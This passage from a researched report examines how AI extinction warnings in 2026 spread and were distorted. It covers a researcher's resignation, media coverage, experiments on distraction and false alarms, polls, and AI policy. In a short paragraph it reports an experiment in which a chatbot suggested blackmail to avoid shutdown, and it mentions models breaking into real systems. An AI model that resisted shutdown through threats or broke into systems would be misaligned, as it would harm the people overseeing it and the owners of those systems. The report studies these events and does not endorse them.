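The post gets one million views if r is 0.9, about as many as Sharma's, and 100 million if r is 0.999. An 11% increase in people's tendency to pass the post on therefore multiplies its audience by 100. Fresh evidence, an angry public and a quick endorsement from Hubinger could each have raised r a little, so the larger audience doesn't require a single large cause.

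The same calculation shows why a warning's reach is a poor measure of its truth. Reach depends on how often people share the warning, and they may share it because it is frightening, timely or absurd. A large audience would be evidence for a warning only if true warnings usually spread further than false ones. The summer's break-ins bear on whether Coxon was right, however many people saw his posts.

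### The charge of fear marketing

Anthropic was weeks away from a stock offering that could value it at $2 trillion, so many people saw Hubinger's reply as either a blunder or deliberate fear marketing, according to Axios. The journalist Bode (2026) argued in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* that the technology industry had persuaded the press to "hyperventilate" over doomsday claims that had almost no basis in reality.

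Coxon's finances are evidence against the charge, at least as it applies to him. He left before his shares vested, so he gave up any gain from a higher Anthropic valuation. He still had some financial interest because he owned equity in OpenAI, but the temporary ban he suggested would probably lower the value of that equity.

The labs also had reasons to fear the publicity. Even before the resignation, Axios described them as "in full panic" about public opinion and said they feared both parties would rush to slow or stop AI before the midterm elections. The Next Web reported that in June the White House had used national-security powers to force two of Anthropic's models offline worldwide. A company with that experience would take a large risk if it tried to sell shares by telling the public that its products might kill everyone and that it had no plan to prevent this.

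Coxon said that executives and senior researchers chose careful words for the press but expressed fear to him privately. If the warnings were marketing, lab staff should sound more alarmed in public than in private. This is one former employee's testimony, but his colleagues' replies support at least the claim that the fear is real. Amodei had expressed a view similar to Hubinger's the year before, when he told Axios that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly".

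OpenAI's political spending also fits the theory badly. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reported that OpenAI was among the backers of super PACs that attack AI safety advocates as "doomers". Super PACs are political groups that can raise unlimited sums. These groups say the warnings serve another commercial purpose, which is to frighten politicians into passing rules that favor Anthropic. Anthropic has said that good governance requires more scrutiny of every AI company, including itself.

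Most of the evidence suggests that the people involved meant what they said and that Anthropic did not plan the publicity. The company may still have gained from the episode, for example if the warnings impressed some investors.

### How a probability changed on its way to the headlines

Coxon had reported what other people believed could happen by the end of the decade, while Hubinger had given his own probability for the next ten years. Journalists and bloggers often combined the two statements when repeating them.

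| Version | Whose view it presents | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon's post | People building AI | End of the decade | None ("could") |
| Hubinger's reply | His own | About September 2036 | More than 10% |
| paddo's summary | Hubinger's | "This decade" | Over 10% |
| Forlini's headline | Coxon's | 2030 | None ("could") |
| NDTV's story | Coxon's and other researchers' | Both 2030 and the next decade | None ("could") |

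The headline in the fourth row is from Forlini (2026), *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, although her article quotes Coxon's actual wording. NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat* attributes Hubinger's phrase "AI could kill all humans" to Coxon.

The small change from "the next decade" to "this decade" more than doubles the near-term risk. If a 10% risk is spread evenly over ten years, the part that falls in the 4.3 years before the end of 2030 is

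1 − 0.9^0.43 ≈ 4.4%

Readers of paddo's version would think Hubinger had put the risk above 10%. The error is larger if Hubinger expects most of the danger to come in the later years, when AI is more capable.

The word "whistleblower" was also misleading because it implies that Coxon had exposed secret wrongdoing. He had told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety in that way, and Ian Krietzberg, a journalist at Puck News, pointed out that Coxon had revealed no private information about either company.

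Readers can interpret the same accurate quotation differently. Axios explained that inside a lab, a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something unprecedented. People outside compare it with the risks they accept from aircraft or medicines, and are horrified. Their alarm is reasonable, because a one-in-ten chance of extinction would be intolerable however uncertain the estimate. But they may not realize how weakly the evidence supports 10% rather than 1% or 30%. The Next Web made this clear by telling readers that Hubinger had given a personal estimate, not a measurement or a company forecast.

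### Press reports about *AI 2027*

Journalists had made similar mistakes with forecasts from outside the labs. In January 2026, after the AI Futures Project lengthened its timelines from *AI 2027*, The Guardian ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The revised forecasts were about when AI would reach certain abilities, and humanity is destroyed in only one of the scenario's two endings. On 27 January, the project published a clarification of how its forecasts had changed, subtitled "Correcting common misunderstandings".

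The year in the scenario's title was especially easy to misread because it was the forecasters' most likely single year for AGI, not their median. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 45% later or never. The most likely single year is 2027, but the median is 2029, because the total passes 50% during that year. If a journalist reports 2027 one month and 2029 the next, the forecast will seem to have moved back two years even though it has not changed.

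The reports were right that the AI Futures Project's timelines had become longer. But a story about a prophet postponing the apocalypse gives readers the impression that the forecast failed, when it had allowed for later dates from the start.

### Marcus's criticism and the journalists' replies

Gary Marcus's first post about the resignation, *Two dire warnings*, paired Coxon's statement with one from the mathematician Terence Tao. A day later, after the CNN interview, Marcus wrote about the coverage and doubted that lab staff understand how AI would exterminate humanity. He argued that even a superintelligent machine that wanted power would need some way to kill every human being. Coxon had not described one, so television viewers heard a frightening conclusion without the argument needed to support it.

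Marcus also defended Coxon against people who called him an entry-level employee or, without real evidence, a Democratic operative. The press could understate Coxon's experience as well as exaggerate his claims. Axios, for example, had described him as a "low-level Anthropic employee for all of four months", which leaves out more than two years of technical work at OpenAI.

Marcus's own headline, *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030*, has a similar problem. Coxon had made the weaker claim that people at the labs believed AI "could" do so, not that it would. Marcus also wrote that whenever people scream about extinction, venture capitalists "toss in billions more", but he gave no evidence that the warnings caused the investment. Swoboda and colleagues found the same gap in earlier versions of this argument.

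Some journalists shared his frustration. Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" because he had offered no specific examples of negligence that anyone could correct. Forlini agreed that he should have provided documents, named projects or proposed legislation. She still thought his resignation was valuable because it might encourage other researchers to speak out, including those who could not meet such a high standard of proof.

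The Next Web gave the best reason for covering Hubinger's estimate when it said the number was newsworthy because of who had given it, not because it was correct. That is largely compatible with Marcus's view. A senior safety researcher's fear of his own company's technology is news even if it is mistaken, as long as reporters present it as his opinion and ask what it is based on.

Bode went further, writing that the press had told the public that software had gained human-level awareness and was about to kill everyone. The Associated Press, Axios and The Next Web did not report that in their stories. They attributed the claims to Coxon and Hubinger, and the Associated Press mentioned sceptics who see such warnings as a way to make products seem all-powerful. These few stories cannot show what most outlets did, but they show that Bode's description was too broad.

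### Studies of how the news presents AI

Larger studies suggest that not all news coverage of AI has been frightening. *An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018) analysed 760 articles from six British outlets over eight months. Nearly 60% were about companies' products, announcements or initiatives, and about a third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (Chuan, Tsai and Cho, 2019) analysed 399 articles from five newspapers. The articles discussed benefits more often than risks, but were more specific about the risks.

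*Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (2024), a much larger study, reached a similar conclusion about tone. Xian, Li and colleagues used language models to sort 24,827 articles from January 2018 to November 2023 by topic and sentiment. Most were neutral to positive. Business stories were more favorable, while stories about regulation and security ranged from neutral to negative. Coverage rose sharply around major AI developments and policy debates.

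Roe and Perkins (2023) examined 671 British headlines from the first five months of 2023, when the pause letter was published, and found that impending danger was a prominent theme. Headlines may be more alarming than their articles, so people who only skim headlines could come away more frightened than those who read the full stories.

These results count against the idea that the media simply spread fear, but they do not measure amplification, because an article can exaggerate AI's power in a cheerful tone or quote a researcher accurately in an alarming one. All four samples predate 2024, so they cannot show how newspapers handled the break-ins or Coxon. To measure amplification directly, researchers could take a random sample of stories about one warning and check whether each correctly reported the speaker, the deadline and the probability, and kept words such as "could".

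### Paid warning videos

Campaign groups also pay to publicize warnings about AI. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, got just over 8,000 views for all the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. One of its paid collaborations with an established creator drew 1.6 million views, and a SciShow episode ControlAI sponsored drew 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects through a digital media program with a planned budget of $100,000 a month, according to the program's application form.

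The groups pay for access to an audience that already trusts the presenter. Some of the videos explain how researchers measure AI progress or describe existing models behaving unexpectedly, rather than predicting extinction. An eight-week creator fellowship in Berkeley required 60% of participants' output to be about AI's effects on society, which could include automation at work. Hank Green, who made the SciShow episode, said he leaned towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us", and he has interviewed critics of AI hype on his personal channel.

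Sponsored videos probably contributed little to the reaction to Coxon. His posts had about 50 times as many views as ControlAI's two collaborations combined. The comparison is rough because playing a video takes more effort than scrolling past a post. The videos may still have made some viewers more likely to take him seriously.

Creators have an incentive to choose the most alarming version of a story. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped at first. Spartz then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail he had found deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video got 10 million views. The new title drew attention to the most frightening detail of the experiment, and most viewers would never read the paper themselves.

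## Experiments and polls on fear, trust and false alarms

Frightening headlines about AI can affect the public in at least four ways. They might distract people from the harm AI is already doing. If the danger doesn't appear, people might stop believing later warnings, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. Some people might become so distressed or fatalistic that they do nothing, or even turn to violence. The headlines might also draw useful attention to a real problem. None of these effects depends directly on whether the warning was accurate, since even an exaggerated warning can lead people to fix a real fault.

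### Distraction from present harms

In 2023, the editors of *Nature* made a well-known version of the distraction charge in an editorial quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, urging people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such talk draws attention away from present risks. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

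Hoes and Gilardi randomly divided participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short introductory text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read five about AI's immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and the control group read none. ChatGPT had adapted the headlines from real ones, using the style of The New York Times throughout so that differences in writing style would not affect the answers.

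In the first experiment, participants then rated only how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. Hoes and Gilardi realized that this question might mix up likelihood and seriousness, so in the second experiment they added separate questions about how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how serious they would be. They asked all three questions in the third.

The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the average rating compared with the control group. The adjusted p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large by chance, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested.

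| Rating | Experiment and scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First, 1–5 | +0.28 | Under 0.01 |
| | Third, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First, 1–5 | +0.18 | Under 0.01 |
| | Third, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
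| | Third, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Seriousness of immediate harm | Second, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The extinction headlines made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe, but did not consistently make them less worried about immediate harm. Only the 0.42-point fall in the second experiment supports the distraction theory, and it narrowly missed statistical significance. The larger third experiment did not reproduce that fall. The simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, which could be due to chance.

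People in the third experiment thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to cause it. This was true in every group, including the one that read five headlines about extinction. Participants rated the two kinds of harm as about equally serious if they happened.

The experiments measured what people thought just after reading five headlines once, so they can't show what months of such headlines do. The control group had already lived through the publicity of 2023, so the comparison shows the effect of five more warnings rather than of hearing about AI extinction for the first time.

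### Why institutions could still be distracted

Critics often worry more about how the warnings affect governments than about how they affect the public. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords said that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments can't test this because they measured individuals' opinions. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review of how people come to see AI as human-like, point out that the experiments don't show what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

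Public alarm about catastrophic AI risk could reduce a regulator's work on present harms even if the public stays just as worried about those harms, because the regulator has limited staff. Suppose an agency has 50 people working on AI, all of them on current problems such as biased hiring software. If the alarm leads the agency to move ten of them to catastrophic risk, present harms get a fifth less attention. But if it leads the legislature to pay for 20 more staff, the agency can work on catastrophic risk without moving anyone. Opinion surveys would look the same in both cases, so researchers would have to check budgets, staffing and laws to find out which one happened.

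### The Harvard survey

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 people who completed an anonymous survey both before and after the event.

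| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| "Very" or "completely" confident in that probability | 17% | 28% |
| Agree that reducing extinction risk should be a global priority | 93% | 96% |
| Strongly agree | 73% | 85% |

The probability question told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely without outside interference.

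People who knew little about the subject changed their minds most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. If increases and decreases had been equally likely, the chance of all nine changes being increases would have been 1 in 512. Among ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and nobody raised one, but two changes are too few to prove much.

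Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the newcomers' answers. But the survey had no control group, so it can't show why their answers changed. The cause could have been Soares's arguments, his manner, an hour spent thinking about the question or a wish to give the answer the speaker wanted. Confidence rose most among the newcomers. Kestin and Soares take the increase as a sign of greater clarity, but a persuasive but mistaken talk could also make people more confident. A better test would randomly assign people to hear Soares, a sceptic or a speaker on an unrelated subject.

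The audience was also unusual. Before Soares had said a word, the median attendee put the risk at 40% to 60%, while AI researchers had given a median of 5% on a similar question in 2023. About 180 people attended, and 40 of the 129 who took the first survey did not take the second. If those 40 did not change their minds, the average rise among all 129 would be

6.4 × 89 / 129 ≈ 4.4 percentage points

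The survey is good evidence that one event can raise a willing audience's estimates for an evening. It can't show how long the change lasted or how people who would never attend such a talk would respond.

### Fatalism and action

At Harvard, participants' strong support for making extinction risk a global priority rose along with their estimates of it. This is mild evidence that extinction warnings don't make people fatalistic, because fatalists should see less point in prevention as they become more pessimistic. However, the participants had chosen to spend an evening on the subject.

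Warnings about extinction seem to be a poor way of getting people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of messages about AI risk on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize them, and messages about existential risk had the least in every demographic group. The paper suggests that this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to connect extinction with their own lives.

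This result is compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's, because worrying people is different from getting them to act. A message that ranks last can also still have some useful effect. But a campaigner who wanted public pressure on the labs would probably do better to talk about jobs. Neither the ranking nor the Harvard survey measures distress. Researchers would have to follow people for months to learn whether warnings make them lose sleep or abandon plans for the future.

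### The attack on Sam Altman's home

The most serious allegation about AI warnings is that they encourage violence. In April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's Sam Altman. Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire* reported that prosecutors had charged a 20-year-old man from Texas, who was also accused of hitting the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair. Police said he was carrying an anti-AI document that suggested he was worried about AI and existential threats. According to The Wall Street Journal, he had also called for "Luigi'ing some tech CEOs", a reference to the man accused of murdering the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare. Two days after the attack, two people allegedly fired a gun near Altman's home. When Gizmodo published its article, police had released the initial suspects in the shooting and nobody had established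 a motive.

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global policy chief, blamed the attack on irresponsible talk about AI, which he said had "consequences". He also said the people he calls doomers have a very dark view of humanity. Gizmodo's writer instead blamed AI executives, arguing that they had spent years telling the public their products could destroy the world. Altman said in 2015 that AI would "most likely" lead, more or less, to the end of the world. Lehane and the writer each had a reason to see the attack as they did, since Lehane was defending his employer against its critics and the writer already thought the executives' warnings were partly a sales tactic.

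The document is some evidence that the accused man feared AI, but it does not show where the fear came from. He might have got it from lab executives, their critics, online forums or films. A single case also cannot show that warnings increase violence, because a person inclined to violence might have taken up another cause. Researchers would need to compare the number of threats and attacks before and after major warnings, and compare those numbers with the number against executives in other unpopular industries.

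### False alarms in the laboratory

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied the cry-wolf effect by threatening volunteers with electric shocks. In one version of his experiment, three warnings over three minutes preceded the shock, and participants could protect themselves at any point. Most who did acted as soon as the first warning began. Breznitz studied fear and protective behavior separately because false alarms may reduce one but not the other. His book *Cry Wolf* (1984) has a chapter on attempts to restore credibility by explaining why an alarm was false. AI forecasters also try to do this when they publish reviews of their errors.

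LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, measured the effect with a game about icy roads. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, gives the details. The final analysis included 354 students, who decided on each of 60 nights whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost $1,000 of play money, and failing to salt before a freeze cost $5,000. Salting therefore made sense whenever

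probability of a freeze × $5,000 > $1,000

or whenever the probability was above 20%. Most of the students received advice from a computer, which recommended salting at different probabilities for different groups. There were 18 freezes.

| Computer advised salting at | Times it did so | False alarms | Freezes missed | Average trust (1–6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | 2.33 |
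| 20% or more | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | 2.63 |
| 30% or more | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | 2.74 |
| 40% or more | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | 2.76 |

The best policy was to advise salting at a 20% chance of freezing, because a missed freeze cost five times as much as unnecessary salt. This policy gave false alarms almost two-thirds of the time. The computer that advised salting at 10% gave nine more false alarms, and students trusted it less and followed its advice less often. In *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, a news release carried by InsuranceNewsNet, LeClerc and Joslyn concluded that false alarms "may indeed be a subtle contributing factor" when people ignore weather warnings.

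Reducing false alarms below the level of the best policy did not help. Students gave their highest trust ratings to the computer that waited for a 40% chance of a freeze before warning them, although it missed 11 of the 18 freezes. Their decisions matched its advice no more often than the decisions of students who saw no advice.

Telling students the probability of a freeze worked better than reducing false alarms. It raised average trust from 2.49 to 2.74 and led students to follow the advice more closely and make better decisions. In an earlier experiment, LeClerc found that students who first saw a run of inaccurate forecasts did not regain their trust when the forecasts improved.

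### Tornado and bushfire warnings

Outside the laboratory, the evidence conflicts. Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, and found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share, a typical difference between areas, raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and injuries by 14% to 32%.

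Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no cry wolf effect when they surveyed more than 4,000 people in 12 southeastern states. On average, about 88% of tornado warnings in the respondents' counties had been false alarms, but the respondents guessed 39%, and their guesses did not correlate with the true figures. People in counties with more false alarms were no less likely to say they had taken protective action after a warning. When asked how a false alarm would affect them, 58% said they would be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, while 38% said they would second-guess them. People were mostly relieved when a tornado did not come, and their anger did not increase.

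People who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have taken action. The odds rose by about 8% for every ten percentage points in their guess at the false alarm rate. This may be because people who follow warnings closely both notice more false alarms and act more often. False alarms themselves probably don't encourage people to take shelter.

Part of the conflict may come from what the researchers measured. Lim and colleagues counted any physical response, including collecting supplies, as protective action. Someone who collected a flashlight and then waited ten minutes to see whether the warning was real would count as having acted, but might still die. Lim and colleagues also cite an earlier study of the 2011 tornado in Joplin, Missouri, where false alarms had been frequent and residents did not respond to the warning in time. False alarms could therefore cause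 deaths by making people hesitate, even if most of them eventually respond.

The link with deaths could also have another cause. Lim and colleagues describe an earlier survey which found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to protect themselves, although these residents did not know how common false alarms were. They seem unlikely to have lost trust because of a failure rate they had not noticed. They may have learned caution or indifference from their neighbours, or those counties may differ in some other way, such as having tornadoes that are harder to detect.

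Repeated warnings don't always make people stop listening. Mackie (2013), in *Warning Fatigue*, studied Australians in bushfire-prone areas. According to Bushfire CRC's *Psychological preparedness for bushfires*, fatigue made people pay less attention to warnings, but it was highest at the start of the fire season and declined as it went on. Fatigue should have grown over the season if the number of warnings were the main cause.

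### How far the findings apply to AI

AI warnings that give a date are the most like tornado warnings, because everyone can see when they fail. Examples include the fear that AI fakes would swamp the 2024 elections and Dario Amodei's prediction about how soon AI would write nearly all code. A warning that AI might one day cause extinction has no deadline, so it can't become a false alarm in the same way, though people may grow tired of hearing it.

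AI warnings also come from many sources, whereas the students in the salting game judged one computer and Americans get their official tornado warnings from one agency. If Elon Musk wrongly predicts AGI by the end of 2026, the public may also trust Anthropic less, although Anthropic did not make the prediction. One accurate warning might likewise make people take all the others more seriously, as may have happened when models broke into real systems in 2026.

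A third difference is that people know what to do when they hear a tornado warning. They can go to the basement, and if no tornado comes they have lost only a few minutes. Most people can do little about an extinction warning except vote, protest or worry. Tests of whether people take shelter are therefore weak evidence of how they will respond to warnings from AI labs.

The calculation behind the salting game applies to AI. When a disaster would do great harm and a precaution has little downside, it makes sense to warn people even if the disaster is unlikely, so many sound warnings will turn out to be false alarms. If the public judges forecasters only by how often their warnings come true, it will stop trusting even the best ones.

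LeClerc and Joslyn's results suggest that stating probabilities can protect against this loss of trust. But people may trust someone who honestly gives a low probability of disaster and still take too few precautions. In an earlier version of the game, salting made sense whenever the chance of a freeze was above about 17%. LeClerc found that when the chance was between 17% and 23%, students who saw the probability salted less often than students who saw only a temperature forecast.

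No published experiment appears to test how a failed AI prediction affects trust in the person who made it. The closest comparison may be Major and Atwood's *Changes in media credibility when a predicted disaster doesn't happen*, a study of how people judged news about a real earthquake prediction that failed. Some found the information less believable afterwards, but others found it more believable. A failed prediction can therefore divide an audience even if average trust barely changes.

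Researchers could easily run an experiment on how the outcomes of past AI forecasts affect trust in new ones. They could show everyone Amodei's newest forecast and randomly assign people to three groups. One group would learn how his prediction about code turned out, another would read about a forecast he got right, such as the one about state-backed hackers, and the third would read about neither. Comparing how much each group believed the new forecast would show how much a failed prediction lowers trust in him and how much a successful one raises it.

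### Polls on the pace and danger of AI

By late 2026, most Americans were worried about AI. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, published in October, reported that 64% of adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*, from Our World in Data, cited the Quinnipiac result and found more negative than positive views in each of the five surveys it compared.

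These figures are much higher than some older ones, partly because the questions were different. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, cites an earlier American survey in which 34% thought high-level AI might be harmful and 12% feared a catastrophe. Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance might say she is "somewhat concerned" that AI could threaten human survival, but not that she expects a catastrophe, so it would be misleading to describe the difference between 12% and 73% as a rise.

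Concern was already widespread in July 2023, more than three years before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. That month, YouGov asked 1,001 American voters whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement, using its exact wording, and 70% did. The statement is about priority rather than worry, so comparing the 70% with the 73% can't show whether concern has grown.

People who tell pollsters that AI is developing too fast may fear for their jobs, their children or their electricity bills. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that most Americans worry more about concrete problems such as job losses than about extinction. In the paper's own survey, 1,110 members of the public saw more risk and less benefit in AI than 119 academic experts did. The paper also cites a study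 in which people who knew more about ChatGPT tended to see AI as riskier, which counts against the idea that public fear is simply ignorance.

### Fear and trust

People can become more afraid without losing trust. A patient may become more afraid after a diagnosis because she trusts the doctor. Similarly, someone who believes Evan Hubinger's warning will become more afraid of AI, but she may also trust him more for speaking openly and trust Anthropic less because it keeps building the technology. A poll that measures only worry would not capture either change in trust.

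Surveys need separate questions about fear of AI, trust in AI companies and trust in the scientists who study it. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an analysis of public preferences about regulation with 14,239 observations, treats perceived AI risk and trust in technology firms as separate factors. High perceived risk and high trust in firms moved people's answers in the same direction, which would be surprising if fear of AI were just distrust of the companies.

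The cry-wolf effect would make people less responsive to warnings, so high concern after years of warnings suggests that the American public as a whole has not stopped listening. Some groups may have stopped, but national averages would hide this. Trust in the labs could also have fallen while fear of AI stayed high.

Polls can't show how much of the concern comes from warnings. Between 2023 and 2026, people also started using AI at work, read about layoffs, argued about data centers and learned that AI models had broken into real companies. Any of these could have made them more worried, even without warnings from lab staff. People who follow AI warnings closely may have been worried to begin with, so comparing them with people who ignore the news would not isolate the effect of the warnings.

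A poll under way when Coxon resigned would provide better evidence. Researchers could compare people interviewed in the days just before 8 September with those interviewed just after, since little else would have changed in between. They would need about 1,450 interviews on each side to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point change from 64%. That is nearly three times as many as YouGov conducted in its 2023 poll.

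## Policy records from 2023 to 2026

Laws, vetoes and executive orders show how governments responded to public fears about AI. Critics say exaggerated warnings led officials to make rules on weak evidence, provoked a backlash against safety advocates, and sped up the race to build AGI by presenting it as imminent. The dates of the records can rule out some explanations, but a policy that followed a warning may still have had another cause.

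### The 2023 executive order

President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* on 30 October 2023, five months after Altman testified to the Senate and three months after Amodei did. The order, published in the Federal Register, required developers to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and to share their safety test results. For models trained mainly on biological data, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Epoch AI has estimated that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the general threshold, so the requirement covered future models rather than those already in use.

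The biological threshold in the order resembles Amodei's warning about weapons. His testimony can't have prompted the order, though, because the White House announced on 21 July, four days before he testified, that it was preparing one. Much of the order deals with discrimination, privacy and workers' rights, which the administration had already addressed in its *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* before ChatGPT came out. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that the president had also watched a *Mission: Impossible* film with an AI villain and "saw plenty more to worry about". The lab leaders' warnings probably influenced the sections on dangerous models, but the White House had other reasons to act.

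The evidence of danger was weak in 2023, when AI tools still gave unreliable guidance on biology. But a requirement to report test results imposes little burden and produces better evidence, so even someone who doubted the warnings could have supported it.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. Three days later, he told officials to review everything agencies had done under it and to write a new action plan (Federal Register, 2025). Republicans had promised the repeal in their platform six months earlier, complaining that the order hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas". There is little sign that officials examined the warnings and found them false before the order was revoked.

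### SB 1047 and SB 53

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill about models that cost more than $100 million to train. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported that developers would have had to write plans for preventing catastrophes, submit them to the state attorney general and be able to turn their models off. The attorney general could have held developers liable for harm. Gluck (2024) wrote in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* that the bill aimed to prevent "critical harms" such as cyberattacks and the creation of weapons of mass destruction. The bill defined these as harms that cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

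Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve, but wrote that any California-only approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". He also argued that the bill could give the public a false sense of security because it covered only large and expensive models. Senator Scott Wiener, who had introduced the bill, replied in a California State Senate press release that Newsom was faulting it both for going too far and for not going far enough. Wiener denied that the bill lacked evidence and pointed out that companies' voluntary safety commitments were unenforceable.

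Supporters of SB 1047 could not point to a model that had caused harm on this scale, and the trials available in 2024 had found that models gave would-be attackers little help. The catastrophic scenarios therefore went beyond the evidence about the models of that year. But the bill was about more powerful models, and it mostly required companies to investigate the danger. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Mowshowitz summarized the main duty as having a safety policy, telling the state what it was and following it. Lobbying may also explain the veto, since OpenAI and many others in Silicon Valley opposed the bill. The bill never took effect, so critics can't cite it as a law that caused harm.

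Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice. Their report, published in June 2025, found growing evidence that AI could help novices with weapons. Newsom still signed a milder bill by Wiener, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto. It requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents, and it protects employees who report dangers. It defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It does not require companies to be able to shut their models down.

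### Election deepfake laws

State laws against election deepfakes are a better example of harmful rules for the critics to use. Texas and California passed the first ones in 2019, well before ChatGPT, so the labs' recent warnings did not start the trend. More than half the states had such a law by 2025.

California added two laws on deceptive election content in September 2024. One allowed people to sue over it, and the other required large platforms to remove or label it. Governor Gavin Newsom had promised to act that July, after Elon Musk shared a fake Kamala Harris advertisement that cloned her voice. Christopher Kohls, who made the video and labelled it a parody, sued the state. Judge John Mendez blocked most of the first law within weeks, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel", and struck it down in August 2025 for violating the right to free speech. He also struck down the platform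 law, because it conflicted with a federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

These laws threatened satire and had little benefit, because few AI fakes went viral in 2024 and most of the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI. An exaggerated warning probably contributed to this bad policy, but it came at least as much from politicians, campaigners and bodies such as the World Economic Forum as from the labs.

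The Federal Communications Commission responded to the fake Biden robocall in New Hampshire with a much narrower measure. In February 2024, weeks after the call, it ruled that a 1991 law restricting artificial voices in phone calls also covered AI voices. The ruling required no new law and did not affect parody videos. The commission later fined the consultant behind the call $6 million.

### The charge of regulatory capture

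Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gets the government to regulate for the industry's benefit rather than the public's. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was responding to an essay by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, and he blamed the company for what he called a frenzy of state regulation that was hurting startups.

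Sacks was right that regulation can protect large companies. If complying with a law cost every AI developer $2 million a year, a startup with $10 million in revenue would lose a fifth of it, while a company with $10 billion would lose 0.02% and might welcome the burden on smaller rivals. But the main duties in SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The same cost would be less than 0.4% of their revenue, and most startups would pay nothing.

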